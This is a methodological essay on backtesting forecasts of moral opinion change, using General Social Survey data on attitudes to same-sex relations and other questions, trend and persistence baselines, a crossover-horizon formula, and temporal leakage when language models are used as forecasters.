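# Choosing the forecast horizon when backtesting predictors of moral change

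## Backtests of moral change and the terms they use

Moral change is a shift over time in what the members of a society hold to be right or wrong. In 1973, about 11% of the American adults who answered the General Social Survey's *homosex* question, on whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong, chose "not wrong at all". In 2022, about 61% did. A predictor of moral change is any method that forecasts such a figure, whether a line through past survey results or a large language model. A tester can backtest a predictor to learn whether it works without waiting decades. The tester gives it only the data up to some past date, has it forecast a later date that has also gone by, and compares the forecast with what happened. The tester has to decide how far apart the two dates should be, which is difficult even for a single survey question.

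### Why anyone wants the forecast

Social scientists use forecasts to test theories of opinion change. A theorist can adjust an account of the past until it fits, but cannot fit a forecast to survey answers nobody has collected yet. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) therefore published forecasts for 102 moral opinions in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* before the next survey results came out. According to their theory, an opinion gains support when people can justify it with arguments that liberals and conservatives both accept, such as arguments about harm or fairness.

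Another reason comes from research on AI. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry that AI systems trained on present-day text and preferences will feed today's values, including moral blind spots, back to their users and so help to fix those values in place. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models this feedback loop formally. *ProgressGym* proposes "progress alignment", in which AI systems learn from historical data how moral views change, and then track or anticipate the change. That plan depends on being able to forecast moral change over a span long enough to matter. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) examines whether language models can do so.

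### One backtest on one question

The survey offers four answers to the question about same-sex relations: "always wrong," "almost always wrong," "wrong only sometimes," and "not wrong at all." Here, the moral position to forecast is the share who chose "not wrong at all" among people who gave one of these four answers.

That definition still leaves open whether to count "don't know" answers in the total. *Public Attitudes toward Homosexuality* (Smith, 2011) counts them and reports 40.6% for 2010, while leaving them out gives 42.4%. Either figure works if the tester uses the same definition at the start and end of the forecast. Mixing them would create a spurious change of nearly two points, about as much as the share really moved between 2010 and 2012.

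The **origin** is the date up to which the predictor may use data. Here it is 2006, when the share was 32.7%. The tester wants a forecast for 2010, the **target date**, so the **horizon**, written h, is four years.

The simplest forecast for 2010 is that the last observed value, 32.7%, will not change. This is called the **persistence forecast**. It makes a good baseline because it requires no insight, so a predictor that cannot beat it adds nothing to the latest survey.

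The **trend forecast** assumes instead that the past average change will carry on. Between 1973 and 2006 the share rose from 11.2% to 32.7%, which is 21.5 points in 33 years, or 0.65 points a year. That yearly average is the **drift**. The forecast is then

trend forecast = last observed value + drift × h = 32.7 + 0.65 × 4 = 35.3%.

In real life the tester would now wait four years for the answer, but in a backtest it is already on record as 42.4%. The persistence forecast missed by 9.7 points and the trend forecast by 7.1. A **test window** is this pairing of an origin with a target date, which yields one scored forecast.

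One window could be a fluke, so the tester moves the origin forward to 2010, works out the drift again with the newly available surveys, forecasts 2014, scores the result, and carries on until the data run out. Forecasters call this procedure walk-forward testing. The training data here always begin in 1973 and grow with each step, although a tester could also drop the oldest years along the way. Four windows fit end to end between 2006 and 2022:

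| Origin | Share at origin (%) | Drift (points a year) | Target date | Trend forecast (%) | Outcome (%) | Trend forecast's miss | Persistence forecast's miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 32.7 | 0.65 | 2010 | 35.3 | 42.4 | 7.1 | 9.7 |
| 2010 | 42.4 | 0.84 | 2014 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 2014 | 49.2 | 0.93 | 2018 | 52.9 | 56.6 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| 2018 | 56.6 | 1.01 | 2022 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

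The **mean squared error (MSE)** combines the four misses into one number by averaging their squares. For the trend forecast it is (7.1² + 3.4² + 3.7² + 0.6²) / 4 = 19.0, and for the persistence forecast 54.1, both in squared percentage points. Squaring gives large misses far more weight than small ones, so the 2006 window alone accounts for two-thirds of the trend forecast's total. The square root of the MSE gives a typical miss in ordinary percentage points, about 4.4 for the trend forecast and 7.4 for the persistence forecast.

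**Skill** compares the two errors:

skill = 1 − (predictor's MSE / persistence forecast's MSE) = 1 − 19.0 / 54.1 = 0.65.

A skill of 1 means perfect forecasts, and 0 means forecasts no better than the persistence forecast, which predicts no change. The trend forecast's squared error was about 65% lower than the persistence forecast's.

These shares come from raw answer counts so that readers can check them by hand. The General Social Survey advises analysts to weight the answers to match the adult population, and a serious backtest should do so. The weights seem to matter little for this question, at least in 2014, the one year that allows a quick check. AP-NORC's *Same-Sex Marriage and Gay Rights* reports a share of 49% for that year, and the raw counts give 49.2%.

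### How much that 0.65 is worth

The four windows show little by themselves, because they all fall in a period when the share choosing "not wrong at all" was climbing steadily, and anyone who picks this question today knows that the answers changed. Smith reports that attitudes changed little from 1973 to 1991, with the share staying at 10–15%.

A tester working in 1980 would have seen a share of 14.6%, up from 11.2% seven years before. That is a drift of 0.49 points a year and, at a horizon of ten years, a trend forecast of 19.5% for 1990. The outcome was 12.8%. The persistence forecast missed by 1.8 points and the trend forecast by 6.7, which works out at a skill of −12.9 for that window. (Skill cannot rise above 1 but has no floor, and when the persistence forecast happens to be nearly right, a moderate miss by the predictor produces an absurd-looking number.)

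Moving the origin to 1990 reverses the result. The drift since 1973 had shrunk to 0.09 points a year, so the trend forecast for 2000 was 13.7%, but the outcome was 28.8%. The two forecasts missed by 15 and 16 points, with the trend forecast only slightly closer. The same method on the same question can therefore look good, harmful or useless, depending on which years the windows cover.

Published backtests reduce this dependence on one question by averaging over many. Strimling and colleagues fixed the target date at 2018, set origins at 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016, and averaged the squared errors over 63 moral opinions at each horizon. They call the origin the "starting point", the persistence forecast the "benchmark", and the MSE the "mean squared deviation". Averaging over many opinions gives a broad measure of how forecasts for 2018 turned out, but all 63 opinions share the same period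 of American history, so anything unusual about those years affects every horizon in the comparison.

Strimling and colleagues also compute the drift on a different scale, the logit. They convert each share y, written as a fraction, to log(y / (1 − y)), add the drift, and convert back. This keeps forecasts between 0 and 100%, because equal steps in logits become ever smaller steps in percentage points as a share nears either limit. A straight line through percentages eventually leaves that range. At one point a year, the 61.2% of 2022 would pass 100% in about 39 years. The two methods diverge over several decades, but over four years the choice of scale makes little difference. From the 2018 origin, with the drift again measured since 1973, the logit version forecasts 61.6% for 2022, while the straight line gave 60.6%.

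### Where the data come from and how far apart they lie

A tester can only score a forecast at a date when somebody measured the outcome, so the shortest possible horizon is the gap between one measurement and the next.

The General Social Survey is the usual source for the United States. It is run by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and its *About the GSS* describes a nationally representative survey of adults that repeats a core of questions each round. The survey began in 1972 and ran almost every year until 1994. Since then it has run in even-numbered years, so for most purposes the shortest horizon is two years. Individual questions can have wider gaps. For example, the one on same-sex relations did not appear in 1972, 1975, 1978, 1983 or 1986. The target sample rose from 1,500 to about 3,000 people a round when the survey moved to even-numbered years, but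 many core questions have gone to only a random two-thirds of the sample since 1988. NORC collected the answers for the 2024 round between April and December 2024 and released them in June 2025 (NORC, 2025).

The pandemic delayed fieldwork for the 2020 round, which ran from December 2020 to May 2021. Strimling and colleagues had registered a two-year forecast and had to extend it to three. The survey also moved from face-to-face interviews to the web, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The 2022 and 2024 rounds combined in-person, phone and online interviews. A backtest whose window crosses 2020, like the one in the last row of the table above, partly scores the predictor on a change in how the survey reached people.

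For other countries the main source is the World Values Survey, which gives a standard questionnaire to nationally representative samples. Its waves began in 1981, 1990, 1995, 1999, 2005, 2010, 2017 and 2024, according to the European University Institute's *World Values Survey* guide. The gaps run from four to nine years, although Dartmouth's *World Values Survey* guide gives the interval as five. Each wave also takes several years to complete. In the eighth wave, Canada and Thailand started in early 2024, while teams in Chile, Germany and elsewhere were still raising money for fieldwork in 2025–2026 (World Values Survey, 2025). Two countries can therefore have quite different horizons between the same pair of waves, so a tester should use the year of each country's interviews rather than the wave's label.

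Historical text goes back much further but is much coarser. Qiu and colleagues sort their collection, which runs from 1221 to 2022, by century, so the shortest horizon it allows is about a hundred years.

### Near targets and far targets

Moral opinion usually changes little over short horizons. In the worked example, the share went from 29.4% to 28.8% between the 1998 and 2000 rounds, so even a very good predictor had almost no change to predict. That stretch was unusually stable for a question that has moved fast, but plenty of moral positions are stable most of the time. In 1983 James A. Davis, the survey's founder, summarised ten years of trends in 111 of its questions. The abstract, among the General Social Survey's *Social Change Reports*, describes the change in most of them as modest and linear. *Sexual morality*, an analysis of the survey's answers up to 2024, finds that the share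 of Americans who think extramarital sex is wrong has hardly changed in more than fifty years. Every survey also has some random error because it questions a few thousand people and not the whole country, and over two years that error can be as large as the change the predictor should have caught. A forecast of no change then scores well, and a backtest has trouble distinguishing a good predictor from one that always makes that forecast.

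Far targets leave enough time for views to change, which gives the predictor something to predict, but there are few of them. Fifty years of surveys contain only two twenty-year windows that do not overlap. Far targets are also hard to predict because a trend has more time to speed up, stall or reverse. In Gallup polls (Gallup 2026), the share of Americans who call same-sex relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, or about 1.5 points a year. A forecaster might well have extended that trend, but the share dropped to 64% the next year and has stayed near that level since.

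If later opinion were better just because it came later, the same drop would mean that same-sex relations became less morally acceptable between 2022 and 2023, and very few people on either side of the question would accept that argument. A predictor with perfect skill would show what people are going to believe, but whether they will be right is a moral question, on which the forecast is no evidence. Qiu and colleagues come close to merging prediction with moral judgment when they score closeness to the values of later centuries as a "measure of progress". Their example of moral progress, the abolition of slavery, is convincing because of the case against slavery, which was as good before abolition as after.

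## Establishing how far ahead the predictor is really forecasting

A tester should choose a horizon that suits the forecast's intended use. Developers replace language models quickly. GPT-4o, for example, was in service for 21 months, from its release on 13 May 2024 (TechTarget) to its removal from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*). A developer who wants such a model to keep up with moral opinion until it is replaced needs forecasts one or two years ahead. The General Social Survey's two-year gap suits that well.

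Claims about values in 2050 need evidence beyond a two-year backtest. Ghenis, for example, publishes GPT-4o's forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, including 80% acceptance of same-sex relations in 2100. Good scores at two years would be little evidence for that figure, because a predictor can earn them mostly by staying close to the latest survey, whereas a forecast for 2100 depends on where the trend ends up. Ghenis calls claims about decades or centuries speculative.

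The tester should also write down the horizons before seeing any scores. Suppose a worthless predictor has an even chance of beating the persistence forecast at any one horizon. If the results at five horizons were independent, it would win at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. The true figure is lower because real horizons overlap, but a tester who reports only the best of the five is still likely to mistake luck for skill. Ghenis, unlike Strimling and colleagues, did not register any forecasts in advance, and describes all the study's analyses as exploratory.

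### Stated and effective horizons

The stated horizon runs from the origin that the tester declares to the target date. The **effective horizon** starts from whatever the predictor has in fact absorbed:

effective horizon = target date − date of the latest information absorbed.

For a line fitted to survey results, the effective horizon is usually longer than the stated horizon because surveys take time to publish. Suppose a forecaster predicts the results of the 2024 survey in January 2023. The midpoint of that survey's interviews was mid-August 2024, so the stated horizon is 1.6 years. But the 2022 results did not come out until May 2023, so the newest figures available were from the pandemic-delayed round of early 2021. That makes the effective horizon about 3.5 years. A backtest that fits the line to the 2022 figures at a January 2023 origin uses data the forecaster could not have had.

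Later revisions to the data can also introduce information from after the origin. The General Social Survey reissues its whole file, back to 1972, in numbered releases. Ghenis used Release 2 of the 1972–2024 file, and Release 3a was out by July 2026. The survey's *What's New in 2024* describes a policy of recoding variables back to the start of their trend where possible. The variables it lists include ethnicity, citizenship and number of siblings, so recoding them probably has little effect on the national share of people giving a particular answer to a moral question. A tester who forecasts ethnic groups separately faces a greater risk and should look for the file as it stood at the origin.

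With language models, the effective horizon is usually the shorter one. A developer trains the model on text up to some cutoff, and a tester who picks an earlier origin cannot remove the later text. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, call the text written between the origin and the cutoff "bridge" data. Such text can help a forecast without containing the answer. For example, news reports of the US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling for same-sex marriage are a strong hint about the 2018 survey result.

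Even a weak leak of this kind can flatter a score. Zhang and Stadie treat the leaked forecast as a blend:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome,

where w, between 0 and 1, measures how far the leak pulls the forecast towards the truth. Suppose the honest forecast would have missed by 10 points. With w = 0.5 it misses by 5, and the squared error drops from 100 to 25, so half the leak brings three-quarters of the benefit. With w = 0.3 the squared error still falls by 51%. The blend is an assumption, and some later information may mislead a model, but the arithmetic shows that a model need not have memorised an answer to earn an inflated skill score.

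### Fourteen years on paper, about three in fact

Ghenis asked gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model with training data up to September 2021, to forecast the 2024 General Social Survey from a 2010 baseline. The 16 questions covered topics such as abortion, premarital sex, the death penalty and trust in other people. The model's mean absolute error was 6.4 points, against 9.2 for the persistence forecast. Using squared errors from Ghenis's table instead gives a skill of 0.49.

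That would be impressive for a fourteen-year forecast, but the training data covered more than eleven of those years, and only the last three or so were certainly unseen. The model cannot have trained on the results of the 2021 survey, because they were released on 1 November 2021, according to the General Social Survey's *Get The Data*. But the rounds from 2012 to 2018 were already public, as were years of other polls and news. Ghenis accepts that the results may be contaminated.

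A rough check is possible, because Ghenis gives the 2018 values for five of the 16 questions. The table shows how far each forecast missed the 2024 result on those five, on average:

| Forecast for 2024 | Average miss (points) |
|---|---|
| Persistence from 2010 | 11.4 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 9.8 |
| Persistence from 2018 | 4.6 |

The model forecast that 37% would say the country spends too little on racial issues, close to the 34% who said so in 2010, although the share had already reached 56% by 2018. So it did not just repeat the 2018 figures, which is some evidence against heavy leakage. But the error makes the headline result less impressive. A predictor with training data up to 2021 should do better than reusing the last survey published before its cutoff, and on these questions it did much worse.

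Ghenis also gives inconsistent counts of correct directions, reporting 15 out of 16 in the text but marking two as wrong in the table. One is the death penalty, where opposition rose from 32% to 40% and the model forecast a fall to 30%. The other is the share of people who call themselves liberal, which was 29% in both years, so there was no direction to predict. The table's marks give 14 out of 16, or 14 out of 15 without the unchanged question.

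The choice of questions can also leak information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that testers select backtest questions knowing what happened next. Ghenis says that all 16 questions had shown some historical change, which puts the persistence forecast at a disadvantage. The question on same-sex relations appears in the study's list of variables but not among the 16 results.

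Ghenis gave that question a cleaner test with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page lists a training cutoff of 1 October 2023, six months before the first interviews for the 2024 survey, so the training data cannot have included the result. The prompt told the model to act as a social scientist in 2021 and gave it past shares up to that year's 62%. GPT-4o forecast 69% for 2024, with a 90% interval of 66 to 72. The survey found 54.7%, though a change in survey method may partly explain the fall. GPT-4o missed by 14.3 points, while persistence, which forecasts no change, missed by 7.3, giving GPT-4o a skill of −2.8. This is the study's most trustworthy test, but one window on one question cannot settle how well GPT-4o forecasts moral change.

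Even here the effective horizon is shorter than the stated three years. GPT-4o's training data ran more than two years past 2021, and the 2022 result of 61% came out before they ended. These are the horizons for the three forecasts of the 2024 survey, counted to the middle of its fieldwork:

| Predictor | Stated origin | Latest information | Stated horizon | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
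| Line fitted to published surveys | January 2023 | Early 2021 | 1.6 years | 3.5 years |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 2010 | September 2021 | 14 years | 2.9 years |
| GPT-4o | 2021 | October 2023 | 3 years | 0.9 years |

### Why a pretend date does not restore the past

Telling GPT-4o that it was a social scientist in 2021 did not remove its knowledge of later years. A prompt can change a model's answers, but it doesn't change the weights set in training, and those weights don't store post-2021 knowledge separately in a form that a prompt could switch off.

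Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, instructed three models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. This worked about 82.5% of the time for direct facts and 70% for the meanings of words, but only 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer without appearing in the question. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020. If it answers 2021, it is using knowledge of the pandemic. Models trained to reason step by step did better on these indirect questions, at 48–72%. Forecasts of moral opinion are mostly indirect in this way, since the later events and laws that shape the answer do not appear in the survey question.

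Better prompts help further. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate the cutoff and recall relevant dated facts before answering. This raised Llama-3.3-70B's average success from 72% to 89.5% on questions about whether various historical events had ever happened. On the indirect questions, the method reached 59–70% across three models, under stricter scoring. At least three in ten answers still failed, and in a real backtest the tester would not know which ones.

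In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions from Metaculus and told them to use no information from after 1 January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff, and the rest after. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the performance gap between the groups. Reading the models' written reasoning would not have exposed the problem, because about 98% of it contained no reference to later events.

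The remaining 52% may not all be leakage. Zhang and Stadie point out that models also have fuller information about the period close to their cutoff, which makes nearby questions easier. In their own check, four of five leading models looked contaminated even on questions that had all resolved after the models' cutoffs. Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence by comparing two models on identical questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, with training data up to about the end of that year, had a mean squared error of 0.136. GPT-5.1, with data up to September, had 0.204, although the two models scored about the same on questions that neither could have seen. Some of DeepSeek's advantage may have come from more recent background information rather than remembered outcomes. This distinction hardly matters for the effective horizon, because both kinds of information date from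 after the pretend cutoff.

A tester can check for this problem without knowing any outcomes. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models a set of economic statistics, told them not to use any other information from after an early cutoff, and then changed only the supposed date of the forecast. A model that obeyed would have given the same forecasts each time, but none of the tested models did. The same test should work on a survey series if the tester relabels the years. Failing it would be a good reason to distrust the stated horizon, although a model could pass and still be using later information.

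The closest evidence on social attitudes comes from *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026), which asked six models how people in a given country had answered the same survey question in an earlier and a later year, across 72 countries. Where opinion had clearly shifted, a model's estimates for both years were closer to the real answers from just one of those years in 80–87% of cases. Naming the year improved 20–44% of the estimates and worsened a similar share. When the prompt gave no year, the answers resembled the newest survey less than half the time. A model told that it is 1999 may therefore produce the attitudes of 2022, or of some year in between, and the tester cannot easily tell which.

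Models trained only on text from before the forecast origin, such as the twelve in *DatedGPT* (2026), cannot have seen the results they are asked to predict. The other way to ensure this is to record forecasts before the results exist, as *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does with official economic statistics. This is slow with moral surveys. Only one new round of the General Social Survey came out between GPT-4o's release and its retirement from ChatGPT.

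### A checklist for the effective horizon

1. Write down the intended use, the horizons that suit it and the surveys to forecast, before running anything.
2. Date each target by the middle of its fieldwork.
3. For a fitted line, list every data series it uses, confirm that each was public at the origin, and note the fieldwork date of the newest figure. Use the data file as it stood at the origin if a copy survives.
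4. For a language model, record the exact version and its cutoff. Names are not enough: a changelog quoted in TestingCatalog's *OpenAI updates GPT-4o and introduces think button for advanced reasoning* moved the cutoff of GPT-4o in ChatGPT from November 2023 to June 2024.
5. Treat the cutoff as the developer's statement and not as proof. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) adds that a model's failure to recall a figure does not show that the figure was absent from its training data. If in doubt, use the release date, as Eliseev and Seleznev do.
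6. Add anything the model received after its main training, including later fine-tuning and web search. Search engines' date filters let later material through, as *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found, so for a model with live search the latest information dates from the day of the test.
7. Subtract the latest of these dates from the target date. If the answer is zero or negative, drop the window, because the predictor may already have had the outcome.
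8. Report the stated and effective horizons side by side, and start the persistence forecast from the newest survey the predictor could have used.

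## Finding the shortest horizon at which "no change" can be beaten

Once the tester knows the effective horizon, they need to check whether it is long enough for a predictor to beat the persistence forecast. Over a year or two, "no change" can be the better forecast even for an opinion that is moving. A simple model of survey results shows at what horizon this stops being true.

### The error in each forecast

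Suppose the true share of people who hold some moral position drifts by c points a year. Events also shift it up or down at random each year, by an amount with variance s². The tester sees only a survey result, which equals the true share plus a random error with variance m². All the random shifts and errors have mean zero and are independent of one another.

Over a horizon of h years, the persistence forecast misses the whole drift, c × h, and all the random shocks, whose variances add up to s²h. It also sets one survey result against another, and each brings its own error, so m² counts twice:

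persistence MSE = c²h² + s²h + 2m².

If the tester knew the drift, the trend forecast would eliminate the first term. In practice the tester has to estimate the drift, here by dividing the difference between the first and last of n past years by n. That estimate includes n years of old shocks and two survey errors, which give it a variance of s²/n + 2m²/n². The forecast multiplies the estimate by h, so it multiplies the estimate's error by h as well.

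The latest survey does double damage. If it came out too high, the forecast starts too high and also climbs too steeply, so its error carries a weight of 1 + h/n. The oldest survey's error has a weight of h/n and the target survey's a weight of 1. The squares of those three weights add up to 2(1 + h/n + h²/n²), which gives

trend MSE = s²h(1 + h/n) + 2m²(1 + h/n + h²/n²).

Subtracting the second formula from the first leaves h²(c² − s²/n − 2m²/n²) − 2m²h/n. The trend forecast wins when this is positive, which happens only beyond the crossover horizon

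h* = (2m²/n) / (c² − s²/n − 2m²/n²).

If the bottom of that fraction is zero or negative, the trend forecast never wins, however far ahead the tester looks.

### Three drifts worked through

If s = 1 and m = 1.5 percentage points, with n = 20 years of past data, the numerator is 4.5/20 = 0.225 and the amount to subtract from c² is 0.05 + 0.01125 = 0.06125.

| Drift, c (points a year) | c² | c² − 0.06125 | Crossover horizon, h* |
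|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.189 | 1.2 years |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.029 | 7.8 years |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.021 | None |

The first row, with a drift of 0.5, is easy to check. At a horizon of one year, the persistence MSE is 5.75 and the trend MSE is 5.79, so "no change" is slightly better. At two years the MSEs are 7.50 and 7.20, so the trend forecast is better, but its skill is only 0.04.

The break-even drift is the square root of 0.06125, or about 0.25 points a year. This is also the typical error in the drift estimate, so a trend is worth extending only when it is larger than that error.

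Survey error creates the crossover. If m were zero, the numerator would be zero, and the trend forecast would beat "no change" either at every horizon or at none. With a drift of 0.3, the crossover comes at 2.9 years when m is 1, 7.8 years when m is 1.5, and 20 years when m is 2. With forty years of data instead of twenty, the 7.8-year crossover falls to 1.8 years, provided the drift stayed the same for all forty years.

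Often the available data fix the horizon, and the tester wants to know which opinions are worth testing at that horizon. Solving the formula for drift gives the smallest drift at which the trend forecast beats "no change". That drift is about 0.42 points a year at two years, the gap between rounds of the General Social Survey, 0.33 at five years, and 0.29 at ten years.

The crossover applies to this trend forecast, and a better predictor could beat the no-change forecast at a shorter horizon. A predictor given the exact drift would beat it at any horizon, though at two years and a drift of 0.5 its skill would be only 0.13. In the same case, even a predictor given the true future share would have an MSE of 2.25, because the target survey has its own error, and this would limit its skill to 0.70. When the drift is zero, the model becomes a random walk. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*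 singles out such series as ones on which the no-change forecast is especially competitive.

### How fast attitudes move in practice

Most measured drifts in US attitudes are close to or below the break-even point. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld (2017) studied 483 attitudes from the General Social Survey of 1972–2016, each measured at least three times over at least ten years. Rosenfeld fitted a straight line to the share of people for or against each one and took the absolute slope. The median slope was 0.24 percentage points a year and the mean 0.34, and 95% of the slopes were below 0.97. The median was similar, at 0.27, for 187 attitudes in another long-running survey, the American National Election Studies.

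So with twenty years of data as noisy as in the worked example, a straight-line forecast would fail to beat "no change" at any horizon for about half of these attitudes. Not all 483 attitudes are moral, but the moral ones vary just as widely. The table also includes rates calculated from figures in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout, 2022), a study of 283 items from the same survey up to 2018.

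| Attitude | Points a year | Crossover horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion should be legal for a woman too poor to afford more children, 1972–2016 (Rosenfeld) | 0.11 | None |
| Median of 483 attitudes (Rosenfeld) | 0.24 | None |
| Mean of 483 attitudes (Rosenfeld) | 0.34 | 4.1 years |
| Extramarital sex is "always wrong", 1976–2018 (Hout) | 0.36 | 3.4 years |
| Same-sex relations are "not wrong at all", 1990–2018 (Hout) | 1.07 | 0.2 years |
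| Marijuana should be legal, 1987–2018 (Hout) | 1.61 | 0.1 years |
| Same-sex couples should have the right to marry, 1988–2016 (Rosenfeld) | 1.76 | 0.1 years |

(The extramarital row may look odd next to the earlier finding that the share who think extramarital sex is wrong has hardly changed. That finding probably counts milder answers as well as "always wrong", which rose from 69% to 84%.)

The fast rows make the trend forecast look better than it is, because they start where the rise started. Support for legal marijuana was 20% in 1973 and 17% in 1987. A tester using 1987 as the origin would have measured a slight fall and projected it forward, just before support rose by 50 points. In the formula, c is the drift that holds over both the past and the forecast period, and a forecaster at the origin doesn't know what it is.

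Using the measured drift in place of the true drift makes the forecast look better than it is. Noise can push the estimate up or down, but the errors no longer cancel once the estimate is squared, so the square is too large by 0.06125 on average. The tester should therefore subtract 0.06125 a second time. This raises the break-even measured drift from 0.25 to 0.35 points a year, slightly more than Rosenfeld's mean.

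Real opinions also move in bursts. Between 1991 and 1993, the share of Americans who called same-sex relations "always wrong" fell from 77.4% to 66.1%. With the values from the worked example, a two-year change should fall within about 2.5 points of the drift two times out of three, so an 11-point drop should practically never happen. A constant drift can't describe both that drop and the eighteen years before it.

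Some of the movement is steadier than that. Hout separates differences between birth cohorts from changes within them, and the differences between cohorts were larger for 195 of the 283 items. Change that comes from older people dying and younger people growing up with other views is slow but fairly dependable, and is the closest match in these data to the model's constant drift. Changes within cohorts are more like the shocks. For example, support for legal marijuana fell in every cohort during the 1980s and began to rise in the 1990s.

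### Where survey error comes from

The most familiar source of error is sample size. For a simple random sample of N people, the standard error of a share p is √(p(1 − p)/N). When the share is near 50%, the standard error is 1.5 points for a survey of 1,100 people, the value used above, and 0.8 points for a survey of 4,000. The error in the difference between two surveys is √2 times as large, or 2.1 points when m is 1.5. By comparison, an attitude with Rosenfeld's median drift moves by about half a point between two rounds of the General Social Survey.

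Changes in question wording are another source of error. Hout cites a 1988 inventory by Tom W. Smith that lists more than 40 slight changes of wording or context in the General Social Survey alone. According to Rosenfeld, interviewers for the American National Election Studies asked about "the women's liberation movement" until 1984 and about "the women's movement" from 1986. A larger sample doesn't reduce this kind of error. The error starts at one date and persists, so in the data it looks like a shift of opinion.

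People also answer differently when someone asks them again. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), more than 400 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Every session included the same six choices. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some may really have changed their minds, and choosing between two patients is harder than answering most survey questions. But answers to ordinary questions vary too. In a General Social Survey panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly, Hout finds a correlation of only 0.62 between people's political views and their views two years earlier.

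This wobble is a much smaller problem when forecasting a national share than when forecasting individuals, because it averages out across many people. When each round draws a fresh sample, the sampling formula already includes it, since the formula covers every reason one answer differs from the next. The wobble also shrinks real changes. If 10% of people on each side gave the opposite answer at random, a true rise of 5 points would show up as 4.

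### The 2021 change of method

The General Social Survey's switch to the web, when the response rate fell to 17%, was a larger disturbance than any of these. NORC mailed invitations to fill in the questionnaire online and still collected 4,032 respondents (Tanenbaum, Geistwhite and Wells, 2023, *A Nonresponse Bias Analysis of the 2021 General Social Survey*), so the sampling error was unusually small. Analysts worry that the 83% who didn't respond may differ from those who did, and that people may answer differently online than they would to an interviewer.

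The evidence on the first point conflicts. Tanenbaum and colleagues at NORC compared 2,216 people who answered on the day the invitation arrived with 200 who took a month or more, treating the slow group as stand-ins for people who never answered. They found insufficient evidence of a substantial increase in bias. Schnabel, Bock and Hout (2024), in *Switch to Web-Based Surveys During COVID-19 Pandemic Left Out the Most Religious*, used the panel data and concluded that the switch had introduced substantial bias and made religion appear to collapse. The panel evidence looks stronger, because the slow group did eventually answer, and Tanenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that they have no information on people who never did. This matters for moral questions because highly religious Americans are more likely to object to same-sex relations, so a survey that misses them will probably overstate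 acceptance.

According to NORC's *What's New in 2022*, people tend to give an interviewer more socially acceptable answers, while on the web they skip more questions and put in less effort. The direction and size of the difference between the two methods vary by question. As long as the method stayed the same, these effects stayed roughly the same and cancelled out in comparisons between years. In 2022 NORC split the sample, offering some households an interview first and others the web first, to help connect the old results with the new. It advises anyone who uses the 2021 or 2022 data to warn readers that an apparent change may come from the method.

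A change of method between origin and target can badly distort the skill measured in a backtest, even though the predictor is exactly as good as before. With a drift of 0.5 and a horizon of two years, the skill is 0.04 if the method stays the same. If a change of method adds 3 points to the result in the same direction as the drift, the persistence MSE rises to 22.5 and the trend MSE to 16.2, so the skill becomes 0.28. If the 3 points go in the opposite direction, the skill becomes −0.54.

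The errors in 2021 were much larger than the formula predicts. With the worked values and Rosenfeld's mean drift, the formula gives a persistence MSE of about 8.5 at three years. When Strimling and colleagues scored their registered forecasts for 60 opinions, the persistence MSE was 32.7 and the trend MSE was 29.7, a skill of 0.09. The change of method and the pandemic may each explain part of the gap, but s = 1 and m = 1.5 are clearly too optimistic for that window.

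### Forecasts up to a year ahead

The best evidence on very short horizons comes from two tournaments described in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023). Teams of social scientists received about three years of monthly American data on 12 measures, including explicit and implicit bias about race and about gender and careers, support for each political party, polarization and life satisfaction. In the first tournament, 86 teams forecast each month from May 2020 to April 2021. In the second, 120 teams forecast the last six of those months with newer data.

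The teams of scientists had to beat three naive methods: the historical average, a random walk and a straight line through past data. The random walk is close to the persistence forecast, but none of the three matches it exactly. In the first tournament the scientists did significantly better than all three on only one of the 12 measures, explicit bias about gender and careers. In the second they did so on five, all measures of racial or gender bias. Their error on political polarization in the second tournament was about twice that of the straight line. A sample of the general public took part only in the first tournament and did about as well as the scientists overall.

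Some measures were much harder to forecast than others. The Forecasting Collaborative scores each team by dividing its average error by the average month-to-month change in the historical data. In the first tournament, scores ranged from 1.04 for explicit gender–career bias to 5.30 for Republican support and 5.92 for implicit bias against African Americans. Comparing teams with the naive methods is a fairer test against "no change", because these scores measure errors in forecasts up to a year ahead, made in a pandemic, against one-month changes from calmer years. A score above 1 therefore does not by itself mean that a team lost to "no change".

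In the first tournament, the error fell from 3.16 in the first six months to 2.59 in the last six, whereas the formulas predict that error grows with the horizon. The teams had started their forecasts near the last figures they saw. Many measures moved sharply away from those figures early in the pandemic, then came part of the way back. The model doesn't account for temporary shocks, and with a single start date, one such shock was enough to reverse the usual pattern.

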